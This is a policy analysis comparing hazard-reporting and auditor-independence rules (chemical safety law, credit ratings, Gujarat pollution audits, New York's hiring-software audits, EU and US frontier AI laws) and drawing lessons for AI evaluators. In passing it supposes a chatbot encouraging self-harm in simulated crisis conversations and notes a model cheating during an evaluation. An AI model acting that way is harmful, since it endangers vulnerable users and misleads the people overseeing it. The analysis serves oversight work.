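Under both laws, the company decides first whether a finding is serious enough to report. A regulator can disagree only if it learns of the finding some other way. Shapira and Zingales argue that the word "substantial" gave chemical companies an easy excuse, since they could admit to evidence of some risk but deny that the risk was substantial. Proving that a chemical harms people can take decades.

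The EPA tried to close this gap in 1991. It told companies to weigh the severity of an effect against the likely exposure, and to give exposure less weight the more severe the effect was. It also told them not to wait for conclusive evidence or consider the chemical's economic benefits. For cancer, birth defects and similar effects, it said they should consider reporting immediately, even if the chemical was still in development and they believed nobody was exposed to it.

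A company that sets its own threshold can also move it. DuPont's original guideline for drinking water was 1 part per billion. Shapira and Zingales say that DuPont raised it to 150 after finding levels above the guideline, but EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* attributes the 150 to a team formed under a state order. The EPA's limit for the area had fallen to 0.5 by 2006 and 0.07 by 2017, so even DuPont's first guideline was too lenient by later standards. AI developers could revise their safety frameworks in the same way.

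The alternative is a fixed list of events that must be reported. Under CPSC's *Time for filing a report*, a company must report within 24 hours if a child chokes on a small part of a toy and dies, suffers serious injury, stops breathing for any length of time or needs treatment by a medical professional. The company doesn't have to judge whether the toy is defective. Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product Safety Notification Requirements* (2008) describes a voluntary CPSC scheme that protected companies from civil penalties if they followed objective reporting criteria. A list can cover only the dangers its drafters thought of, so a list for AI would work well for known risks, such as help with weapons, but would need a general clause for the rest.

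A very low threshold for reporting has drawbacks too. CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report". The EPA received about 16,000 initial reports under section 8(e) in 28 years, or fewer than 600 a year. An AI developer's automated tests could turn up that many worrying answers in an afternoon, so an AI rule would have to cover findings about a model rather than single bad answers.

A reporting duty can also discourage research. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The EPA could not easily order the study because PFOA was already in use when the law took effect, which meant the agency needed evidence of substantial risk before it could require tests. Most of that evidence was in DuPont's files. Congress did not change this part of the law until 2016.

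### An invented finding

Suppose an outside evaluator runs 500 simulated conversations between a chatbot and users in crisis, and the chatbot encourages self-harm in 20 of them, or 4%. A developer could easily face a finding like this. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is likely between about 2.6% and 6.1%, so the fault is probably not due to chance.

The developer could argue against reporting the result because no real person was hurt, the evaluator chose difficult conversations, and a competitor's chatbot might do worse. Under the EPA's approach, these reasons would carry little weight because the possible harm is death. Likely exposure also matters. If 1,000 real users a week talk to the chatbot in a crisis, a 4% rate means 40 dangerous conversations a week. Even if real conversations go wrong only a tenth as often as the simulated ones, there would be four a week, which seems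 enough to require a report.

The EPA's guidance on chemicals in development would favour reporting a fault in an unreleased chatbot, while section 15(b) covers only products that a company has distributed. A guide from IADC, an association of defence lawyers, explains that the law defines a consumer product as an "article" or part of one, so section 15(b) may not apply even to released chatbots. The case for reporting a fault in an unreleased chatbot is weaker than the case for reporting a virus finding, since the developer can fix the fault before anyone uses the product.

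A fixed percentage would make the duty clearer but easier to avoid. If the threshold were 5%, this developer would have nothing to report, and one with a worse chatbot could stay below it by choosing gentler conversations. Requiring a report after even one bad answer would encourage developers to run small tests. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 4% has about a 66% chance of completing ten conversations without a failure, but less than a 2% chance of completing 100. A numerical threshold therefore needs a minimum number of conversations and a set of scenarios that the developer did not choose.

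Neither section 8(e) nor section 15(b) requires an outside laboratory to report what it finds for a client. An AI rule could require the evaluator to report as well, much as European food law requires laboratories as well as their clients to give notice of studies. The developer could still argue that 4% was acceptable, but it would have to make that argument to the regulator.

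## Who pays the tester: credit ratings and an experiment in Gujarat

Requiring evaluators to report hazards works only if they are willing to write down what they find. They may hesitate when the company they test chooses and pays them. Bond markets and Indian factories provide better evidence on this conflict of interest than AI does.

### Shopping for a rating

A company that borrows money by selling bonds usually wants an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate how likely it is to repay. The company, known as the issuer, normally pays for the rating, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009), a proposal from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that agencies paid by issuers had produced 98% of the current ratings from registered agencies.

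Before hiring an agency, an issuer could ask several for a preliminary rating, meaning the grade they would probably give. It could then hire the most generous one, and investors would see only that agency's rating. This practice, called ratings shopping, combines selective commissioning with selective publication. It also gives agencies a reason to be generous, because a strict one loses the job. Between January 2007 and January 2008, mortgage-backed securities with the top rating, AAA, lost 70% of their value, although that figure doesn't measure how much shopping contributed.

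Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone doesn't explain why ratings became inflated when they did. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the trigger was the growing complexity of the securities. In their model, every agency gives an honest, unbiased estimate, but agencies disagree more about complex securities than about simple ones. The issuer of a complex security therefore gains more by asking several agencies and publishing the highest rating, which is usually too high.

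When an issuer publishes only the highest rating it is offered, the error depends on how much the agencies disagree. As a rough calculation, suppose three agencies' estimates follow a bell curve around the grade a bond deserves. The highest of the three will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. If the standard deviation is a tenth of a grade, the error is negligible. If it is two grades, the published rating will be about 1.7 grades too high on average, or about 2.3 with five agencies. More competition among testers can therefore make published results less accurate, even if every tester is honest.

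Investors who understand this can mark down every rating they see, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models an issuer that buys ratings one at a time and decides which to disclose. The issuer can hide some ratings when investors don't know which ones exist, as in the earlier model of silence. Ratings then become less reliable, and money goes to the wrong projects.

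*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies that suggest commercial interests also affected the agencies' own judgement. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of complex security. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The difference in ratings could have many causes, but it was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which is harder to explain without commercial influence.

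### What American regulators did about it

The SEC lets issuers pay for ratings as long as the agencies disclose and manage the conflict of interest, but it bans some of the more dangerous arrangements. An agency may not rate a client that provides 10% or more of its net revenue, or a security that it helped to design. Staff who decide ratings may not negotiate the fee or accept gifts worth more than $25.

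In 2008 an agreement between the three largest agencies and New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, required issuers to pay up front, so that an agency's fee would no longer depend on whether the issuer liked its rating. The agreement also required some disclosure about preliminary ratings, but an agency could still lose the job of rating the issuer's next bond. In February 2009 the SEC also ordered agencies to publish, after a six-month delay, the histories of a random 10% of the issuer-paid ratings in each large class (Federal Register, 2009). Investors could use these histories to check how accurate an agency's past ratings had been.

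The SEC's proposal of autumn 2009 dealt with shopping more directly. An issuer that used a rating to sell securities to the public would have to disclose every preliminary rating it had obtained from other agencies, and any final rating it had obtained but not used. The SEC defined "preliminary" broadly to include spoken hints, ranges, and opinions on a security's general design given before anyone had chosen its loans. Issuers would also have to say who had paid for the rating and what other services the agency had sold them.

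The proposal had two gaps. First, an issuer could still talk a single agency into raising its preliminary rating, because the SEC exempted the agency that gave the final rating. According to an SEC statement at the time, the commission didn't want to limit necessary conversations between agencies and issuers. Second, an issuer that heard only bad opinions and sold its bonds without using a rating would have nothing to disclose.

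The SEC also asked for comments on several possible drawbacks. An agency's early opinion, based on incomplete information, might mislead investors. Issuers might stop approaching small or new agencies if every conversation could end up in a prospectus, which would help the large agencies keep their position. AI developers could raise both points against a rule requiring them to disclose every informal trial with an evaluator. The concern about newcomers seems more serious, because a developer can briefly explain why an early result is unreliable, but a new evaluator can't build a reputation if no developer will try it.

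The SEC's *Proposed Rule* page shows that officials met Moody's in January 2010 and Standard & Poor's that March. The commission had not adopted the proposal by 2018, and the SEC's index of its 2009 proposals lists no final rule for it. According to Retirement Income Journal's *SEC Moves to Bolster Oversight of Rating Agencies*, another part of the 2009 package aimed to give competing agencies the data behind complex securities so that they could publish ratings nobody had commissioned. The equivalent for AI would be to give uninvited testers the same access as commissioned ones.

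None of these measures changed who chooses the agency. In 2017, a former Standard & Poor's official and an economist proposed a new way of selecting agencies, but other agencies resisted it, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Ratings Services Skeptical About Former S&P Official's Proposal to Address Rating Shopping* (2017). Five years later, the campaign group Better Markets was still criticizing the process in *SEC Must Do More To Reform the Corrupt, Conflict-Ridden Credit Ratings Process* (2022).

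### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues found no market where an enacted reform had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors, so they tested such a reform with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order had required the state's more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to both the factory and the regulator.

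On paper the system had strong safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

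The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. A random half (233 factories) had their audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
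3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

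Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of the factories under the old rules, without warning their auditors. Duflo and colleagues compared what the auditors reported with what the engineers found. The percentages for the new rules are approximate because they are sums of the study's statistical estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
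| Readings that the engineers found within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, many auditors seem to have invented their figures. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of the engineers' did. A figure slightly under the limit kept the factory out of trouble and drew less attention than a very low one. The new rules reduced this pattern, but 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

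About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. This makes sense because they risked the most severe punishment if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

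### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test the changes separately, and argue that some would probably fail alone. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing figures. Re-checks would do less if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in work. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

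The evidence about the individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. That suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after an unexpected re-check, perhaps because they realised that re-checks could happen there too.

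Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more pollution where the factory neither chose nor paid them. This rules out the explanation that the new rules simply attracted more honest auditors. Because the Gujarat firms' honesty depended on the terms of the job, a developer's assurance that its evaluators have integrity does little to address worries about who pays them.

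The reform had limits too. Each year about 30% of the factories submitted no audit, although the regulator could close them for failing to do so. Under the old rules, the dirtiest factories seem to have been the most likely not to submit one. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

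### Changes of auditor

Companies with shares on American stock exchanges also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not include this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC does require companies to explain any change of auditor.

When a company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce it within four business days. It must describe any disagreement in the past two financial years, or since, that the auditor would have mentioned in the audit report if it had gone unresolved. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, and publish the letter. If the company consulted the new auditor about a disputed question before hiring it, it must disclose that too, which makes it harder to look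 for an auditor who will give the opinion it wants.

A similar rule would suit AI developers well, because it would reveal no trade secrets and give attackers nothing to use. A developer can now stop inviting an evaluator after a harsh report, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the evaluator from telling anyone. If the developer had to announce the change and publish the evaluator's letter, it would gain less by punishing the evaluator, who could then write a harsh report with less fear.

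The rule would need some adjustment because a listed company has one main auditor at a time, while a developer may use several evaluators for one model and none of them for the next. The duty could apply whenever an evaluator that tested a developer's last major model doesn't test the next one. Often the reason will be ordinary, such as a staff shortage at the evaluator, and could be given in one sentence.

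### Payment and independence in AI testing

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI evaluators, so we can only compare their situation with that of the Gujarat auditors. In some ways the evaluators' position is worse, because an audit firm in Gujarat that lost one factory could find another among hundreds, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If an evaluator earned all its income equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would provide about 17%. Under the SEC's 10% rule, a rating agency in that position could not rate any of them.

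Repeat business matters at least as much. Developers release several models a year, so an evaluator is nearly always hoping for another invitation. Duflo and colleagues note that testers may have more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy in a market with few firms, but that this did not keep reporting reliable in the United States, even in very concentrated markets.

Payment in kind, such as access to unreleased models, creates a conflict of interest that outside funding can't remove. Some evaluators, such as METR, refuse fees but still need this access, which only the developer can grant. A central pool like Gujarat's could pay an evaluator's staff and buy computing time at the normal price (a later section covers proposals for pooled funding), but the evaluator would still depend on the developer if the developer could refuse it access. Gujarat's factories had to admit the auditor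 they were assigned. Credits for using a developer's models may also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer than it appears, if it comes to rely on them for its other research.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI tests. A specialist in biology can't take over a hacking test, and an embedded evaluator may need weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to get to know a client. A developer could also help vet a list of evaluators for security, as long as someone else chose from the list.

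The biggest difference is that AI testing has no standard measure to check results against. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the reading with a legal limit. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model would help a novice grow a virus, one of them may be biased, or they may have chosen different questions, novices or ways of scoring. Even METR's single evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave very different time horizons depending on how METR counted cheating. Skreta and Veldkamp's reasoning implies that this much disagreement also makes shopping for an evaluator more rewarding.

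Some AI tests would be easy to re-check. A second evaluator could give the same fixed set of questions to the same version of a model, or confirm that the published scores match the recorded answers. Bonuses for accuracy would be risky for more open-ended tests, because an evaluator paid to agree with other evaluators would learn to report what the others expected to find.

Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory, which they credit to Rahman (2012), that whoever hires an inspector can secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. This might suit AI better than it suited factories. A government institute or the manager of a central fund could occasionally give an evaluator a model with a fault deliberately trained into it, so that the right answer was known. An evaluator that missed the fault, or found it but didn't report it, would lose future work.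 Such tests would show only how well evaluators find and report planted faults, which may be easier to detect than natural ones. They would also require a developer's cooperation or a capable model that anyone can download and retrain.

The Gujarat results also suggest that publication alone may not be enough. The auditors' reports went to the regulator, not the public. Under the old rules the regulator received many reports but believed they were too inaccurate to use as evidence, so its review was mostly a formality. A law that made AI developers publish every commissioned test, but let them choose and pay the evaluators, could also produce many unreliable reports. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly where factories faced serious penalties. An AI developer in a country without a regulator faces no such penalties, and it may have little reason to act on an honest report if the report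 also stays private.

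## Hiring software: New York City's law on published bias audits

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on such software to have an outsider audit it for bias every year, and to publish a summary. Before that, the companies that sold the software decided whether to order an audit and who could read it. HireVue and pymetrics each ordered one in 2020, on very different terms.

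### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue's software scores applicants' recorded video interviews and their performance in short games. The company hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to look for unfairness in one use of the software, ranking recent graduates. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also warned that the case ORCAA had studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that ORCAA had taken HireVue's word for which faults it had fixed.

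In its announcement, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable sentence and called the case "representative". Anyone who wanted to check this had to sign a legal agreement before reading the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Engler (2021) accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit but could not quote the passages that supported the accusation, because downloading the report required agreeing not to share it. Trade secrets hardly explain this restriction, since the report contains no source code or applicants' data and HireVue had already published fairly detailed accounts of how its assessments worked.

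The audit did some good. It prompted an analysis, which found that the software was setting aside very short answers, such as "I don't know", for human reviewers and that minority candidates gave more of these answers. HireVue then changed how it handled such answers.

The software from pymetrics had applicants play games and compared their play with that of an employer's best staff. The company paid Northeastern University $104,465 to audit it, under a contract signed in March 2020. The last instalment was due a month before the final report, so pymetrics could not make payment depend on the findings. The company had 30 days to read a draft, ask the university to remove confidential information and start fixing any faults, which the university would then mention in the report. If pymetrics did not reply in time, the university could publish. OpenAI's 2025 clause, by contrast, sets no deadline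 and requires written approval.

The contract also barred pymetrics from editing the report, and from using the university's name in publicity without permission, except to say that the audit existed and what it was for. This made it harder for pymetrics to advertise one flattering sentence, as HireVue had done. Wilson, who led the audit, promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors, which protected the company's secrets without restricting what the university could publish. Wilson later posted the contract, the budget and the final report, with one section redacted, in *Algorithm Audits*.

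| | HireVue and ORCAA | pymetrics and Northeastern |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use of ready-made assessments, chosen by HireVue | Five questions about whether the standard software followed pymetrics' own fairness rules |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Source code, documents and data |
| Payment | A fee from the client | A grant to the university, paid before the findings arrived |
| Publication | HireVue released the report to readers who agreed not to share it | The university could publish bad results, but not code, data or internal manuals |

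Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the software did check each new model for large differences between groups. They fed it manipulated data and could not get a biased model past the check. But nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics employee from skipping the check. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors thought reasonable.

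The audit had good publication terms but a limited scope. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question pymetrics' choice of fairness standard or to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also did not investigate whether the games predicted job performance. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the audit much more thorough than HireVue's, but noted that it disclosed no bias figures for finished models. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper says they did not alter the audit's methods or results. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) used the paper as their main example in a critique of corporate influence on research. They pointed to medicine's long experience of conflicts of interest when companies fund evaluations of their own products.

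Companies that volunteer for an audit probably also expect to do well. O'Neil said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that lawyers often turned ORCAA down because, if it found a problem their company could not fix, "we have lost plausible deniability". This was the most common reason ORCAA did not get a job. Making audits compulsory should remove the option to refuse them.

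### What Local Law 144 requires

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and hires the auditor.

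The law does not cover all hiring software. The tool must use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and the employer must do one of the following:

- rely on that output alone
- give it more weight than any other criterion
- use it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones

Suppose a bank bases its hiring decisions 40% on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on the applicant's experience. The law covers the software. If the bank cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same and its score may still determine who gets the job.

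The penalty for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day. The law does not say whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation. If each tool does, an employer that failed to publish a tool's audit for a year would pay at most $547,500.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software passes 120 men (30%) and 66 women (22%). The impact ratio for women is 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination. Audits under Local Law 144 must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

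Employers have a fair reason to worry about publishing these figures when few people have applied. If software passes 30% of men and 30% of women in the long run, and 50 of each apply, chance alone will push the ratio below 0.8 about 45% of the time. With 1,000 of each, that would happen roughly once in 1,000 audits.

The city's rules reduce this problem by letting employers that use the same tool pool their data and letting auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024), for example, uses pooled data on applicants to several employers across the country. Both rules make the figures more stable, but pooling can hide one employer's bad results, and the 2% rule often leaves the smallest minorities, such as Native Americans, without figures.

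A ratio can also look reassuring because of the cutoff the auditor uses. For tools that score applicants, the city's rule compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The share of women above the median is then about 0.85 times the share of men. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the ratio among those chosen is about 0.70, but the employer could still publish the 0.85 figure.

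Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit. Companies may still present the audit as a pass. Harver, which now sells the pymetrics assessments, says in a public summary that the firm BABL AI audited them and found that they "meet the required standards for fairness", although the law contains no such standards.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

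| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| No city jobs at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. But Gerchick et al. (2025) also found few audits in a later search. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one.

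Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 95% of employers with no posted audit broke the law. Some may use no such tool, or use one in a way the law does not cover. Others may be waiting for an auditor, or may never have heard of the law. Some may have posted the audit where the students did not look, and employers can legally send the notice by mail or email. Others may be hiding a bad audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". It is the problem of silence described earlier, and it persists here even though a law requires publication. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

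Some employers appear to hide bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits, only nine were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. The two findings are not directly comparable, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low one breaks the rule. More direct evidence comes from several auditors who said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer in the sample had posted an audit with low ratios for two groups and removed it before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

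An employer can have a rational reason to hide a bad audit. A published ratio of 0.6 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission a reason to investigate, and the law doesn't protect employers from lawsuits if they publish. Such protection might lead employers to publish more bad results, but it could also make it harder for victims of discrimination to win compensation.

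Even honest publication did little to help applicants. The students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding anything, and none of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants also had nothing to compare the figures with, because employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

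### The Comptroller's audit and changes in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. An applicant who does not know that software rejected them has little reason to complain, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases it had missed. The city's 311 telephone line also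 mishandled 75% of test calls about hiring tools, according to the recruitment website Employsome.

The 17 cases are only "potential" breaches, so they do not give a true rate of non-compliance. But the gap between 17 and one is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. According to the Comptroller's summary, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit. So city officials were often in much the same position as the Cornell students.

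The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More active inspections would help, since an employer is more likely to post an audit with bad results if it expects someone to ask for it. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how these tools affect employees. The study may supply some of the missing information, but it does not oblige any employer to publish an audit.

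Amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit employers from using AI to discriminate and require them to give notice about their use of AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). By contrast, Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure and report discrimination, though other laws in New York City prohibit it.

### How employers avoid publishing a bad audit

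Suppose an employer commissions an audit and learns that its software passes women at 60% of the rate for men. The public won't see that figure if the employer asks the seller to repair the software and later publishes a better audit, gives the score less weight so that the law no longer applies, or posts nothing and hopes that nobody asks.

The employer can also stop using the software in New York. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding them even without enforcement. This may protect some applicants from a biased tool, but hundreds of other employers may use the same software and will not learn the audit result. Usually only the seller can repair the software, but the law places no duty on sellers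 because the city has authority over local employers and not over software companies based elsewhere.

AI developers could avoid a publication law in the same way if it let them decide which models or tests it covered. OpenAI did something similar under its voluntary promises when it decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and needed no system card.

Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest a common public database of audits and a minimum acceptable ratio. The first change matters most because, without it, an employer missing from the database could still say that the law did not apply. The database would, however, save applicants from searching 17 web pages.

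The city could also make every large employer file a short statement each year, either naming its hiring tools and their auditors or declaring that it uses none. An employer with a bad audit would then have to disclose the tool or make a false statement. Inspectors could check the statements against software sellers' customer lists where the sellers agreed to share them or a court could compel them to.

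## Frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

Under New York City's law on hiring software, an employer can avoid an audit by giving the software's score slightly less weight. Developers of the most capable AI models can't avoid regulation as easily, because whether the laws apply to them depends mainly on how much computing power they used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, and impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

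None of these laws simply orders developers to publish outside evaluators' findings. Under the EU's rules, detailed results go to a regulator and the public gets a summary at most. The three states rely on summaries that developers write themselves, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

### The European Union's report to the regulator

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The practical details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to extracts from the Commission's website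 collected by AI for Less Suffering. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must contain all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain how testers ran and scored each test. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the developer from showing only flattering examples, but rare faults are unlikely to appear in only five samples. A model that fails 4% of the time has about an 82% chance of showing no failure in five samples.

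The developer must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. This should make it harder for a developer to keep a bad result secret by fixing the model afterwards, because a developer that follows the code has to tell the AI Office how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards failed, even if it considers the test of the earlier version out of date.

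The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, but it must first send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office may therefore see the test results themselves three weeks after customers start using the model.

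### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect those secrets. Signatories must give them enough access, which can include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, which is longer than METR had with GPT-5 or SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

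A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on simple benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But the developer can also use an earlier model that no outsider ever tested, provided that model was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 and the developer knows it well and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

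The other exception is for developers that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. These developers must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable. With so few evaluators available, some such exception is probably necessary. But a developer that offers evaluators poor terms will get fewer applicants, and could then use the shortage to excuse not appointing one. The developer must justify the absence of an outside evaluator in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least question a weak search.

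The developer must also give the AI Office any available reports by the evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A badly drafted contract might therefore keep an evaluator's report from the regulator. The developer must separately supply all relevant results, without any such exception, so the AI Office should still learn what the evaluator found, though perhaps in the developer's words.

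### What Europeans can read

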